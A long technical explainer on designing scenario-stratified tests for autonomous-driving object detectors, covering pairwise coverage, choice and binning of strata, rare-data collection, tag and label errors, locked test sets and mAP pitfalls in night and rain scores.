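Gladisch and colleagues also checked two public driving datasets. Neither recorded conditions in detail, so they used the presence or absence of each labelled class, such as trucks or tunnels, as attributes. In Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and 464 validation images covered 82.9%. In principle, 13 well-chosen images could cover every pair. Some of the gaps are artefacts of a few labels that have the same value in every image, but others are real, such as the lack of tunnels in the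 validation images. In A2D2, a larger dataset, 10,557 images covered 96.4% of the pairs.

The method also makes a list of test conditions easier to extend. In a model of roads and lanes with 1.8 trillion combinations, 420 test conditions covered all pairs. The team had initially assumed normal road friction. When they added friction as an attribute, they could keep the 420 conditions and needed 63 more.

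Gladisch and colleagues measured coverage and tested no model, so their work doesn't show that pairwise sets find failures. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) later generated test images for driving by applying combinations of transformations to an existing image. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) found that testing frameworks still lacked a systematic way to explore robustness across combinations.

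The most direct evidence comes from a related task, answering questions about photographs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of change to the question's text, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations on every question. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26–29% of the questions they had passed both unaltered and with each change applied alone. Testing a pairwise set of 25 combinations found 53–57% of these vulnerable questions. Testing the 25 combinations with both changes at full strength found 65–68%, and testing 25 chosen because other models had failed on them found about 80%.

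Pairwise coverage is therefore more useful for checking a list of scenarios than for writing one. It reveals that the list omits rain on the highway at dusk, but testers find more failures for the same effort by using some knowledge of where models tend to fail. Looser measures of coverage are weaker checks. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) defines one that is complete when every tag, such as "rain" or "dark", occurs at least once in each category of scenario. A database could meet that requirement without any recording of rain in the dark.

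### Frequency, harm and physical reasons

A scenario can earn its own stratum because it is common, because a miss in it does great harm, or because there is a physical reason to expect the model to fail. ISO 21448 defines risk as the combination of how probable harm is and how severe it is. Applied roughly to missed objects, this gives

expected harm in a scenario = number of objects × miss rate × harm per miss

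The tester can estimate the number of objects and the harm in advance. The miss rate isn't known until the test measures it, so the best available guess is based on a physical reason to expect misses.

In the earlier example, rainy nights accounted for 1.6% of the objects but 9% of the misses (96 of 1,080). If a miss on a rainy night did ten times as much harm as a miss elsewhere, perhaps because more of the missed objects were pedestrians in front of fast cars, rainy nights would account for 49% of the harm. A tester who chose strata by frequency alone would have left rainy nights out.

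Choosing scenarios by how often they occur mostly selects conditions that already dominate the pooled score. Dry daytime driving still needs a stratum, because a recall of 70% in rain means little without a figure for dry weather. Harm depends more on what the model misses and how fast the car is going than on the weather. For example, missing a parked car at walking pace damages a bumper. Choosing scenarios by harm therefore favors splitting by road and by object.

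ISO 21448 defines terms that apply to scenarios chosen for physical reasons. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. A condition is only a "potential triggering condition" until someone has shown that it can cause such a reaction, so a stratum chosen for a physical reason tests a potential triggering condition.

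The reason for including a scenario should be a specific mechanism that could make the model fail. A low sun saturates part of the image, droplets on the lens bend and blur it, and dark clothing against a dark hedge leaves little contrast to detect. The mechanism also depends on the sensor. Darkness is a strong reason to expect trouble from a camera but a weak one for lidar. A company that switches to another kind of sensor but keeps its old list can therefore focus its testing on the wrong scenarios.

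Checklists help testers find mechanisms. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* describes CV-HAZOP, a list of more than 1,000 things that can make an image hard to interpret, compiled through a risk analysis. Building a stratum for every entry is impractical, but a tester can pick out the entries that occur within the ODD. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, similarly argue for choosing test data by the defects one expects, since a dataset covering every real situation would be impossibly large.

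Physical reasons the model might fail are the best way to find candidate scenarios, and frequency and harm are the best way to decide which to keep. Glare from a welder's torch may well blind the camera, but a robotaxi will hardly ever drive past one, so that scenario can be left out. But a scenario where a miss would probably kill someone, such as a pedestrian on the highway, deserves its own stratum even if nobody can think of a reason the model would fail there.

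### Single attributes and crossed strata

The robotaxi company could split its test set by one attribute at a time, such as rainfall or light. With six attributes and four strata for each, that gives 24 strata, and each object counts in six of them, one per attribute. Each stratum is large, so its score is relatively precise. Crossed strata, which combine attributes, such as heavy rain on the highway at night, are much smaller, and each object belongs to only one.

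Single-attribute strata average over everything else, as when YOLOv8's unremarkable fog score concealed a poor result on the highway. They can also blame the wrong attribute. Suppose a model finds 90% of objects by day and 60% at night, and rain makes no difference at all. If 80% of the objects recorded in rain were recorded at night, compared with 20% of those in dry weather, then

recall in rain = 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66

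recall in dry weather = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

If a model seems to lose 18 points in rain, its developers may respond by collecting more data in rain. But testing each combination of rain and light could show that the model scores 90% by day and 60% at night, whether or not it is raining. The apparent effect of rain would then come from the rain data having a larger share of night scenes.

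A sensible compromise is to cross the few attributes that are likely to make each other worse and report the rest singly. Crossing light with rainfall gives the robotaxi company 16 strata, and the values of the other four attributes add 16 more. The company can also add specific three-way combinations that it has a reason to expect will cause failures, such as wet roads, darkness and oncoming headlights. The total stays below 40, though some strata may still have too little data to measure without extra recording.

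### Cutting rainfall and distance into bins

Rainfall, distance and the height of the sun are continuous, but strata and pairwise tests need a limited set of values. For example, *CosFly* (2026), a drone navigation project, used 6 of its simulator's 13 weather settings. It defined 15 combinations of the atmospheric settings and crossed these with 4 positions of the sun to get 60 configurations.

On real roads, the cuts between scenarios should fall where something changes for the car. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 83 metres from 100 km/h. Cuts near 30 and 90 metres therefore separate objects the car must already have detected at those speeds from objects it still has time to detect. For rainfall, a cut might fall at the rate where the ODD ends or where the company switches to a lower speed. Both kinds of cut should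 be numbers, in metres or millimetres per hour, because two people will sort the same frames differently if the label is only "heavy".

Dividing a quantity such as distance into wide bins hides failures, as other averages do, and narrow bins leave too few examples in each. For a quantity with no natural cutoff, recording the value itself and plotting performance against it works better. Testers can group recorded distances into bins later, but they can't recover the distances from a tag such as "far".

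### SensorRainFall

A test track lets the tester vary the weather and lighting while holding nearly everything else constant. Jiang, Shi and colleagues recorded the SensorRainFall dataset for *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2026) on a track in Virginia with towers that produce artificial rain. They used the same two targets, a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian, in four conditions: clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. The 1,231 images show the targets at distances from 4 to 250 metres. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain. Because the poncho made the dummy easier to see, the team kept it on in dry weather too.

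The design does not include a clear night. Comparing the two daylight conditions shows the effect of rain by day, and comparing rainy day with rainy night shows the effect of darkness in rain. But without a clear night, nobody can tell from these data whether a failure on the rainy night requires rain. The amount of rain is also uncertain, because the paper gives 64 millimetres per hour while its supplement gives nominal rates of 20 and 40.

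Jiang and colleagues wanted a score in metres. For each image they multiply the IoU of the model's most confident box by its confidence, so a well-placed, confident box scores close to 1. They fit a smooth curve to these scores over distance, and estimate how widely the scores scatter around it in each stretch of the track. The perception characteristics distance (PCD) is then

PCD = largest distance at which P(score > y) > p

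where y is the quality required and p is how often the model must reach it. Suppose that at 80 metres the scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and y is 0.5. Assuming a normal distribution, as the team does, the model exceeds 0.5 about 69% of the time. That is enough if p is 0.5 but not if p is 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it would exceed 0.5 about 84% of the time and pass both, so the measure rewards steadiness as well as a high average.

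The average PCD (aPCD) combines the results for many values of y and p. The table shows the aPCD for the sedan in metres, taken from the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance*. None of the five detectors was trained on these images.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
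| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Deformable DETR is the best detector in clear daylight and the worst on a rainy night, while the reverse is true of GLIP. Their averages over the four conditions are almost equal, at 42.7 and 43.6 metres, although Deformable DETR is close to useless in the dark.

Jiang and colleagues overstate the case when they say that conventional scores fail to reflect such differences. Deformable DETR's AP also falls, from 0.511 on a clear day to 0.056 on a rainy night, and the two kinds of score give broadly similar results in 11 of their 16 experiments. But they rank different detectors first for the sedan on a rainy night. DyHead has the higher AP, 0.144 to GLIP's 0.133, while GLIP's aPCD is 16 metres longer because its scores are higher and steadier over distance.

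A distance-based score also helps when strata contain objects at different distances. The pedestrian was 153 metres away on average in the rainy daylight images and 108 metres away in the clear ones, so a plain average mixes the effects of rain and distance. Plotting the score against distance separates the two effects, at least at distances where both conditions have images.

PCD can hide failures at shorter distances because it is the *largest* distance that meets the requirement. A model that fails to detect the car between 40 and 60 metres but detects it again at 80 would have a PCD of 80 metres, so a tester should also look at the curve. aPCD averages over strict and lenient requirements, so it is not a distance at which the model is reliable. To compare a model with a stopping distance, the tester has to choose one y and one p.

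### Fixing the list before the results

The list of strata, including how conditions are combined, the bin edges and the exclusions, has to be final before anyone sees how the model scores on the test set. Otherwise the people who set the boundaries can change the result, even unintentionally.

Suppose every stratum must reach a recall of 80%. On rainy nights on the highway, the model finds 64 of 160 objects (40%), and on dry nights it finds 756 of 840 (90%). Merging the two strata into "highway at night", which someone might defend as a more natural category, gives a recall of 820/1,000 = 82%, and the model passes. Moving the line between light and moderate rain can have the same effect, and there is usually a reasonable argument for moving it.

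Searching through the results for bad strata creates the opposite problem, because a stratum can look bad by chance. If a model is equally good everywhere and each stratum has a 5% chance of looking bad, the probability that at least one of 24 independent strata looks bad is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. A team that keeps inventing new ways to divide the data will eventually find one that looks bad, and may spend months fixing a weakness that doesn't exist.

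Under this rule, testers can still use results from development data, earlier models or other companies' models to write the list, much as Wan and Wang chose their most productive combinations from the failures of other models. If someone notices a weakness in an unlisted scenario in the test results, the tester should report it as a suspicion, add the scenario to the next version of the list and check it on new recordings.

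## Collecting, tagging and holding out the data

The robotaxi company now has a list of strata and needs labelled recordings for each. Ordinary driving fills the rare strata very slowly. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building driving simulations from dashcam videos, points out that each extra hour of fleet driving mostly adds common scenarios, so rare ones become more and more expensive to collect. If 0.5% of the company's driving is on the highway on rainy nights, recording ten hours of it takes about 2,000 hours of ordinary driving.

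### Targeted drives and log searches

Rain and darkness are predictable, so the cheapest way to fill those strata is to send a car out at night or when rain is forecast. The drives should cover many nights and roads, because ten hours of data from only two storms mostly reflect the particular conditions of those storms. Caesar and colleagues planned their routes to vary the district, time of day and weather, then picked the 1,000 nuScenes scenes from 15 hours of driving in 84 recordings.

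Developers can't predict events such as a mattress on the road, so they search for them in recordings they already have, called logs. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes KITScenes LongTail, a dataset drawn from two years of recordings that were filtered for bad weather, road closures, accidents and other rare events. It contains 1,000 scenarios of nine seconds each, or 2.5 hours in total. Since 88% of these took place by day, only about 120 cover all other lighting conditions, and those are divided among training, validation and test sets.

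The simplest searches use metadata such as time, position, speed and the objects that the car's software detected. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo combined rules based on such metadata with a multimodal language model to find scenarios in 11 categories, including construction zones, debris and vehicles cutting in. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total. The published dataset has 4,021 segments.

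That 0.03% is the share of driving that Waymo's rules and reviewers selected, so it depends on how selective they were. The rules also rely on automatic labels, which is a problem for testing perception because a pedestrian whom the labelling software missed can't trigger a rule about pedestrians.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, to rate 30-second front-camera clips from 1 (routine) to 10 (very difficult or rare). Experts then reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 82% of them. A clip qualified only if something unusual changed what the car did, for example by making it brake. This rule is sensible for a dataset about driving decisions, but a perception test that used it could miss important failures, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake for her and the clip could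 be left out.

The 82% is the precision of the search. Its recall is unknown, because the experts reviewed only clips the search had flagged. A tester can estimate recall by checking a random sample of the rejected clips. Suppose a search flags 1,000 of 100,000 clips and 820 of them are correct. If reviewers then find 10 relevant clips among 1,000 random rejects, the 99,000 rejects contain about 990 relevant clips, and the search found only 820 of about 1,810, or 45%. It probably missed the less obvious ones.

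Another approach is to search written descriptions of scenes. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used a language model to extract the elements of each scene from such descriptions and scored them by inverse document frequency, usually defined as

rarity of an element = log(number of scenes / number of scenes that mention it)

With natural logarithms, something mentioned in one of 10,000 scenes scores 9.2, and something mentioned in half of them scores 0.7. The team ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and kept 1,000. This scoring works well for an overturned lorry but badly for an operating scenario. "Rain", "night" and "highway" may each be common, so a scene with all three gets a low score even if the combination is rare, and the tester has to count combinations instead.

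Where there are no descriptions, the tester can search by image. A neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the search returns the frames whose numbers are closest to those of an example. A search that starts from one picture of fog on a highway will mostly find more pictures like it.

After the search, the tester should draw frames at random from the whole stratum. The company might label every suitable frame from rainy nights on the highway and one in 200 from dry afternoons. It has to record both sampling rates, because otherwise nobody can later weight the results to match how often each condition occurs on the road.

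### Frames on which the current model fails

Filling a rare stratum with the current model's failures biases the test against that model. Testers are often tempted to do this because the failures are easy to find even without labels, for example where a pedestrian disappears from the detections for half a second and then comes back. Such failures are still valuable as training data.

Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of the 1,000 objects in a stratum, and 60 of the missed objects are the same. Both have a recall of 90%, but on a test made of the 100 objects that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, so B looks much better. Retraining A can also produce a false improvement, because the new version will find some borderline objects that the old one missed, and the test leaves out the objects that only the new version misses.

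Pooling the failures of both models makes the comparison between A and B fair, but the test is still biased against both. At least one of them missed each of the 140 pooled objects, and each model finds 40, or 29%. A third model with the same 90% recall on the full stratum might miss only 80 of the 140 and score 43%.

A failure is better used as a clue to a condition that may be difficult for the model. If A misses pedestrians where headlights reflect off a wet road, the tester can find all frames that meet that condition, including those where A succeeded, and draw from them at random for the next version of the test. The original failures can go into the training data, but the rest of the drives they came from should then go there too.

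A general-purpose model that selects clips can introduce a similar bias. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose difficult clips and draft some reference answers, then included it among the models they tested. The choice of clips could lower Gemini's score, and the drafts could raise it, although experts corrected the drafts.

### Keeping drives together

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. Caesar and colleagues annotated two frames per second, and their cars averaged 16 km/h, so a car moved about two metres between annotated frames. If a tester shuffles the frames and puts 20% of them in the test set, the chance that a test frame has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The model is then tested on the same pedestrians it trained on, recorded half a second earlier or later.

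This may have inflated the 16-point gain that Gohari and colleagues got from retraining YOLOv8. If the training data included frames next to the test frames, part of the gain could come from training on the same streets and cars that appear in the test.

Keeping each 20-second scene entirely in training or testing stops the most similar frames from appearing in both sets, but other close matches can remain. The 84 nuScenes recordings yielded about 12 scenes each, and two scenes from the same recording may share a street, a rainstorm and a smear on the lens. It is therefore safest to keep each drive entirely in one set. The simplest way to enforce this is to assign the drive to a set on the day it is recorded, before anyone searches it. The equivalent in medical imaging is to keep all of a patient's images in the same set.

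Even when the data is split by drive, the same junction can appear on both sides, with the same parked cars if the drives were close together in time. Whether that matters depends on where the robotaxis will drive. If they will only drive on streets the company has already mapped, the test should cover those streets on later dates. If the company plans to expand, it should also hold out entire districts or cities. Xu and colleagues did this in Waymo's dataset, where several cities appear only in the test set.

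### Spreading rain and night over five folds

Because whole scenes are large units, a rare condition may have few of them. Pang, Morris and Radha (2023), in *TransCAR*, count 27 rain scenes and 15 night scenes among the 150 in the official nuScenes validation set. Cross-validation provides more test scenes by using every scene for testing once. Boschmann and Söffker, in *Complementary and situation sensitive object detection*, divided 850 nuScenes scenes into five folds of 170. They trained a detector on four folds, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test set once, so that every scene was tested with a model that had not trained on it.

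The table shows the number of scenes in each fold. "Rain" means rain by day, and "night" means a dry night.

| Fold | Rain | Night | Rain and night | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 27 | 8 | 111 |
| 2 | 67 | 24 | 2 | 77 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 160 |
| 4 | 41 | 27 | 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 153 |
| Total | 149 | 83 | 16 | 602 |
| Balanced fold | about 30 | about 17 | about 3 | about 120 |

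The folds are equal in size but far from balanced. Fold 1 contains eight of the 16 rainy-night scenes, so the model tested on that fold trained on only the other eight. The model tested on fold 4 trained on 15 rainy-night scenes. Differences in results between folds therefore partly reflect what each model trained on.

To balance the folds, a tester can start with the rarest condition. The tester takes the drives that contain rainy nights, largest first, and assigns each one to the fold with the fewest rainy-night scenes so far. The tester then does the same for dry nights and daytime rain, and uses the remaining drives to bring each fold up to about 170 scenes. Exact balance may be impossible. If the 16 rainy-night scenes came from only three drives, two folds would have none, and the tester would need more recordings.

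Boschmann and Söffker tested four lidar detectors. All four had their highest AP for cars on rainy nights (88.4% to 90.7%), but their AP for pedestrians was 2 to 8 points lower on rainy nights than in the "other" scenes. They suggest that results for rainy nights may have varied most because the sample was small. Cross-validation evaluates five versions of each detector instead of the one that goes into the car, so it is better for judging a training method than for approving a finished model.

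### Wrong tags

The results for a stratum depend on how its scenes were tagged. Caesar and colleagues tagged a scene as rainy if there were drops on the windshield, whether or not rain was falling. When they tested three early detectors on the rain scenes, mAP was 10% lower than on the whole validation set for one detector, 6% lower for another and 3% higher for the third. They give the tag as one possible reason these differences were small. In the same comparison for night scenes, mAP was 36% to 58% lower.

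Pang and colleagues checked some of the rain frames by hand and found that several came from just before or after the rain. The dataset describes the weather once per scene, so every frame in a scene gets the same tag. Cars in the rain scenes were also closer to the recording vehicle, which made them easier to detect. The similar car APs of the baseline camera detector, 54.2% in rain and 54.7% otherwise, are therefore weak evidence that rain does no harm.

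Wrong tags usually make a condition look less harmful than it is. Suppose a model finds 60% of objects in falling rain and 90% in dry weather, and a third of the objects tagged "rain" actually appear in dry weather. Then

measured recall in rain = 2/3 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.70

The apparent loss is 20 points instead of 30. A tester who has checked a sample of tags by hand can reverse this calculation, but only if the wrongly tagged frames are like other dry frames. Frames from just after a shower differ because the road is wet and there are drops on the lens.

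It's better to record falling rain, wet road and drops on the lens as three separate tags for each frame. Some tags don't need human judgement. The height of the sun can be calculated from the time and location, and a rain gauge near the route measures rainfall in millimetres per hour. The tags should not come from the model under test, because a detector that performs poorly in fog may also fail to recognise fog.

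### Objects that annotators miss

Darkness, fog and distance also make objects harder for annotators to label. Caesar and colleagues note this for objects that are poorly visible at night. Missed labels distort both precision and recall. Suppose a stratum contains 100 pedestrians and annotators mark 80 of them. The model detects 60 of the marked pedestrians and 5 of the unmarked ones, and reports 5 pedestrians where there are none. Measured recall is then 75% although true recall is 65%, and measured precision is about 86% although true precision is about 93%, because the 5 unmarked pedestrians it detected count as false alarms.

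| | Against all 100 pedestrians | Against the 80 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 65/100 = 65% | 60/80 = 75% |
| Precision | 65/70 = 93% | 60/70 = 86% |

Recall looks too high because the unmarked pedestrians, who are mostly the hardest to see, are not counted. Precision looks too low because the test counts five correct detections as false alarms. A model that detects pedestrians the annotators missed in the dark would therefore lose precision.

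Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022), in *Far3Det*, studied this problem at distances beyond 50 metres. Annotators rely heavily on lidar to place 3D boxes, and lidar returns few points from far away. Almost half of the annotated objects beyond 50 metres have no lidar points, compared with 15.6% across all distances in the nuScenes training set. Annotators could still label these objects from camera images or by interpolating from frames in which lidar had detected them, but they left out many distant objects.

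Checking every box would have cost too much, so the team looked for reliable annotators instead. They assumed that one person usually labels a whole scene and is consistent within it. They sampled 20 frames from each scene in the official validation set and looked for distant objects that had not been labeled. They discarded any scene in which one of these frames had more than two. The remaining 38 of the 150 scenes make up the Far nuScenes subset.

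Selecting scenes by label quality could also favour easy scenes, since an annotator can't miss distant objects on an empty road. That doesn't seem to have been the main effect here, because Far nuScenes has more annotated distant objects per frame than the full set. But the same method might keep only the foggy scenes with the thinnest fog, so the tester should compare the scenes kept with those discarded.

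A rare stratum usually has too few examples to discard three quarters of them. Annotators can instead label it more carefully by viewing camera and lidar data side by side and checking later frames, where the car is closer and the object is clear. On a test track the problem mostly disappears, because the team knows where it put the targets.

### Simulated and altered images

With synthetic images, testers don't have to wait for bad weather or do most of the labelling. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language in which a tester describes a type of scene, such as one with a badly parked car, and lets details like the car's exact position vary at random. A simulator then renders as many examples as the tester wants, with correct labels. This works however rare the condition is on real roads, as long as the language can describe it and the simulator can draw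 it.

Some rare conditions are hard to simulate. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) started with about 80 types of rare scenario and dropped those that were hard to build, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. The loss was tolerable because the benchmark is about how road users interact, but these scenarios would have been some of the most useful for a perception test.

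The other approach is to alter real images. Wu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *UniDA3D*, made night, fog and rain versions of nuScenes. For night, a neural network translated daytime pictures into dark ones. For rain, a program generated noise, smeared it into streaks and blended it with the picture. The fog follows a physical law, applied to each pixel:

foggy brightness = t × clear brightness + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

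Here t is the share of light that reaches the camera without scattering, and it falls with distance. A dark coat with a brightness of 0.2 is in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.4. If t is 0.3 and the fog has a brightness of 0.9, the coat's brightness in the image is 0.69 and the wall's is 0.75. The difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06.

| Method | What it changes | What it tends to leave out |
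|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the whole scene | real textures, sensor noise, anything hard to model |
| Computed fog | contrast, according to estimated distance | moisture on the lens, halos around lamps, slower traffic |
| Painted rain | streaks across the image | reflections on the road, spray, drops on the lens, umbrellas |
| Day turned into night | brightness and colour | true headlight glare, detail lost in darkness, emptier streets |

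Wu and colleagues warn that these changes may distort the shape and appearance of objects, making the original boxes less suitable as training labels. They therefore trained on boxes predicted by a second copy of the model. But in testing, they still scored detections against the original boxes, including any around objects that the fog completely hid.

Their results also show that such scores are hard to interpret. BEVFormer-base and BEVStereo, two camera detectors, have similar mAPs in the artificial night (30.3 and 29.4) and fog (36.7 and 33.5). In the artificial rain, BEVFormer-base drops to 17.3 while BEVStereo scores 30.3. BEVFormer-base may be poor in real rain or poor at ignoring painted streaks. Wu and colleagues scored all the detectors on synthesized images, so their comparison can't show which.

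The evidence that synthetic scores predict real ones is indirect. Fremont and colleagues cite research in which detectors trained only on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* performed well on real photographs. The game's images are evidently similar enough to real ones to learn from. It doesn't follow that a model with a recall of 60% in the game's rain will have 60% in real rain, or that whichever of two models does better in the game will also do better on the road.

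Where real data exist, a tester can check whether artificial images give similar results. The nuScenes validation set contains 602 real night frames, so a team could score half a dozen models on those and on artificial night images, and see whether the models' scores drop by similar amounts and rank in the same order. Good agreement would justify some trust in the same night generator on other streets, but it would not be evidence about the fog generator, which works differently.

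Without such a check, synthetic images are better for finding weaknesses than for measuring them, so testers should not use a synthetic score to decide whether a stratum passes. Fremont and colleagues used simulated scenes to show that a car detector did much worse when one car partly hid another, and they fixed this by adding more such scenes to its training data. A tester who finds a weakness this way can then collect real footage of that condition.

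### A working set and a locked set

A held-out stratum becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to pick the best version of a model, even if nobody trains on it, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of 80%, and the stratum has 160 independent objects. The standard error of each measured recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 160), or 3.2 points. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winning version will appear to have a recall of about 86%.

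With 10,000 objects, the same selection would add only 0.7 points, so repeated use makes scores on rare strata unreliable much faster than the score on the whole test set. The 6-point figure is an upper estimate, because successive versions of a model tend to miss the same objects. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to about 4 points. But developers also look at the missed objects and adjust the model until it finds them, and formulas for random selection don't account for this.

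The remedy is to divide each stratum into a working set and a locked set, again keeping each drive whole. Developers can use the working set as often as they like. Someone outside the team keeps the locked set, runs it only on release candidates, logs every run, and reports the scores without showing any frames. Once a developer has seen what the model missed in the locked set, that set becomes part of the working set, and new recordings have to replace it.

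Public benchmarks use a similar arrangement. Xu and colleagues published the human ratings for Waymo's validation segments but withheld those for the test segments, and Huang and colleagues kept 1,000 of their 20,000 clips private. Each submission to a public leaderboard still reveals some information about the withheld data, so organisers need to limit how often each team can enter.

Sixteen rainy-night scenes are hardly enough for one set, so they should all go into the locked set. Developers can work with synthetic images or older footage they have already seen. Where both sets exist, comparing their results shows how much developers have overfitted to the working set. For example, recall on rainy nights might have risen since the last release by 7 points on the working set and 2 points on the locked set. If both sets have enough rainy-night scenes to measure such changes, about 5 points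 of the working-set gain do not carry over to unseen scenes.

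## Scoring each scenario so that the scores can be compared

With labelled data in every stratum, the robotaxi company could compute mAP for each one as usual. But the scores for rainy nights and dry afternoons might differ for reasons that have little to do with how well the model detects objects. The rainy nights may contain no buses, fewer pedestrians per frame or cars that happen to be closer, and each of these changes the mAP.

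### Classes with nothing to find

In *ContextualFusion*, Sural, Sahu and Rajkumar (2024) tested several detectors on the nuScenes validation set, then separately on its rain frames and its night frames. The 600 or so night frames contain no buses, trailers, construction vehicles or traffic cones. A program that calculates mAP over ten classes can either leave these four out and average over the other six, or count each as zero and still divide by ten.

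The choice makes a large difference for BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data. Sural and colleagues report an mAP of 66.8 for it over all frames and 61.3 at night. The other mAPs in this table are averages of the APs they report for individual classes.

| Classes in the mean | All frames | Night | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten over all frames, six at night (as printed) | 66.8 | 61.3 | 5.5 |
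| The same six in both | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.6 |
| Ten in both, with absent classes as zero | 66.8 | 36.8 | 30.0 |

Only the second row is a fair comparison. The first row understates the loss because the four absent classes are hard ones. Their APs average 56.0 over all frames, so dropping them raises the mean even if darkness has no effect. The third row overstates the loss because it gives absent classes such as buses a zero, with no evidence of whether the model would have detected them. Under that rule, even a perfect detector would have a night mAP of 60.

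The ContextualFusion table seems to mix the two rules. Sural and colleagues state that they averaged over six classes at night, and the figures for BEVFusion and their own detector match that. But the six night APs of BEVDet, a camera detector, add up to 153.4, and its printed mAP of 15.3 is that sum divided by ten. The APs of TransFusion-L, a lidar detector, add up to 364.5, and its printed mAP of 36.7 is also close to a tenth of the sum. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but dividing by six would give 25.6 for BEVDet and 60.8 for TransFusion-L.

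| Detector | Sensors | All frames, six classes | Night, as printed | Night, six classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | camera | 38.9 | 15.3 | 25.6 |
| TransFusion-L | lidar | 72.0 | 36.7 | 60.8 |
| BEVFusion | both | 73.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| ContextualFusion | both | 74.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 |

On the same six classes, BEVFusion beats the lidar detector by half a point at night. The printed figures put its lead at almost 25 points, which would be a strong argument for adding cameras. ContextualFusion, which weights the camera and lidar differently depending on whether it is dark or raining, still leads the lidar detector by 12 points on the same six classes, but barriers and bicycles account for 11 of those points. ContextualFusion also does slightly worse at night than over all frames on these classes, although its printed score is higher at night (73.0) than over all frames (67.2).

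The zeros come from the 10% recall cut-off in the nuScenes scoring, which no model can reach on a class with no objects. COCO's evaluation program leaves absent classes out of the mean. To find out which rule a program follows, a tester can feed it the ground truth as the model's output. If the mAP is 60 instead of 100, the program is counting absent classes as zero.

This probably accounts for a good part of the night losses that Caesar and colleagues reported, which were 36% for the lidar detector PointPillars and 58% for the camera detector MonoDIS. The four absent classes contribute 28% of PointPillars' mAP on the nuScenes test set and 30% of MonoDIS's. Setting them to zero would cost the detectors that much even if darkness had no effect on the other six. For PointPillars, the share of the mAP that survives on those six is then

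(1 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.89

so its loss would be about 11%, and the same calculation gives 40% for MonoDIS. These are rough figures, because the night losses come from the validation set and a different version of MonoDIS. Caesar and colleagues mention that night scenes have few objects and are harder to annotate, but they don't mention absent classes. If the zeros are there, the finding that darkness hurts cameras holds up, while most of the lidar detector's loss disappears.

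Other papers may have the same problem. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports an mAP of 62.8 by day and 35.4 at night for CenterPoint, a lidar detector. If the night figure counts four of the ten classes as zero, CenterPoint's mean over the other six is 59.0. Zeros also shrink the differences between models. ContextualFusion's lead over BEVFusion at night is 11.7 points when averaged over six classes and would be 7.0 over all ten. *SemanticBEVFusion* (2022) claims a lead over BEVFusion of 0.7 to 1.3 points by day, in sun and in rain, but none at night. With differences this small, a reader needs to know how many classes each mean covers.

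The simplest remedy is to compare two strata only on classes that occur in both. With 30 or 40 strata, though, the only classes common to all of them may be cars and pedestrians. It is then better to report each class separately, with its number of objects, and print a dash where there are none. The report should also count false alarms for absent classes, because leaving those classes out of the mean hides these errors. For example, if the night stratum contains no buses, a model could report a bus in every tenth frame without lowering its score.

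### Emptier roads

Precision depends on how many objects there are to find. Suppose a model finds 80% of the objects and raises 100 false alarms in each of two strata of 100 frames. If the daytime stratum has 1,000 objects and the night stratum has 100, the model's precision is about 89% in the daytime stratum and 44% in the night stratum.

precision by day = 800 / (800 + 100) = 0.89

precision at night = 80 / (80 + 100) = 0.44

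At night, the model is no worse at finding objects and produces no more false detections, but its precision falls by half and its AP also drops.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) grouped the frames of the nuScenes test set by their number of objects and scored three detectors on each group. All three had their lowest mAP in frames with ten objects or fewer. Noah, a lidar detector, scored 0.48 in those frames and 0.63 in frames with 11 to 20 objects. MonoDIS scored 0.19 and 0.24 in the same two groups. The pattern is less regular above 20 objects. The number of objects may not be the only cause, because the emptiest frames probably include many of the night scenes, where camera-based detection works poorly.

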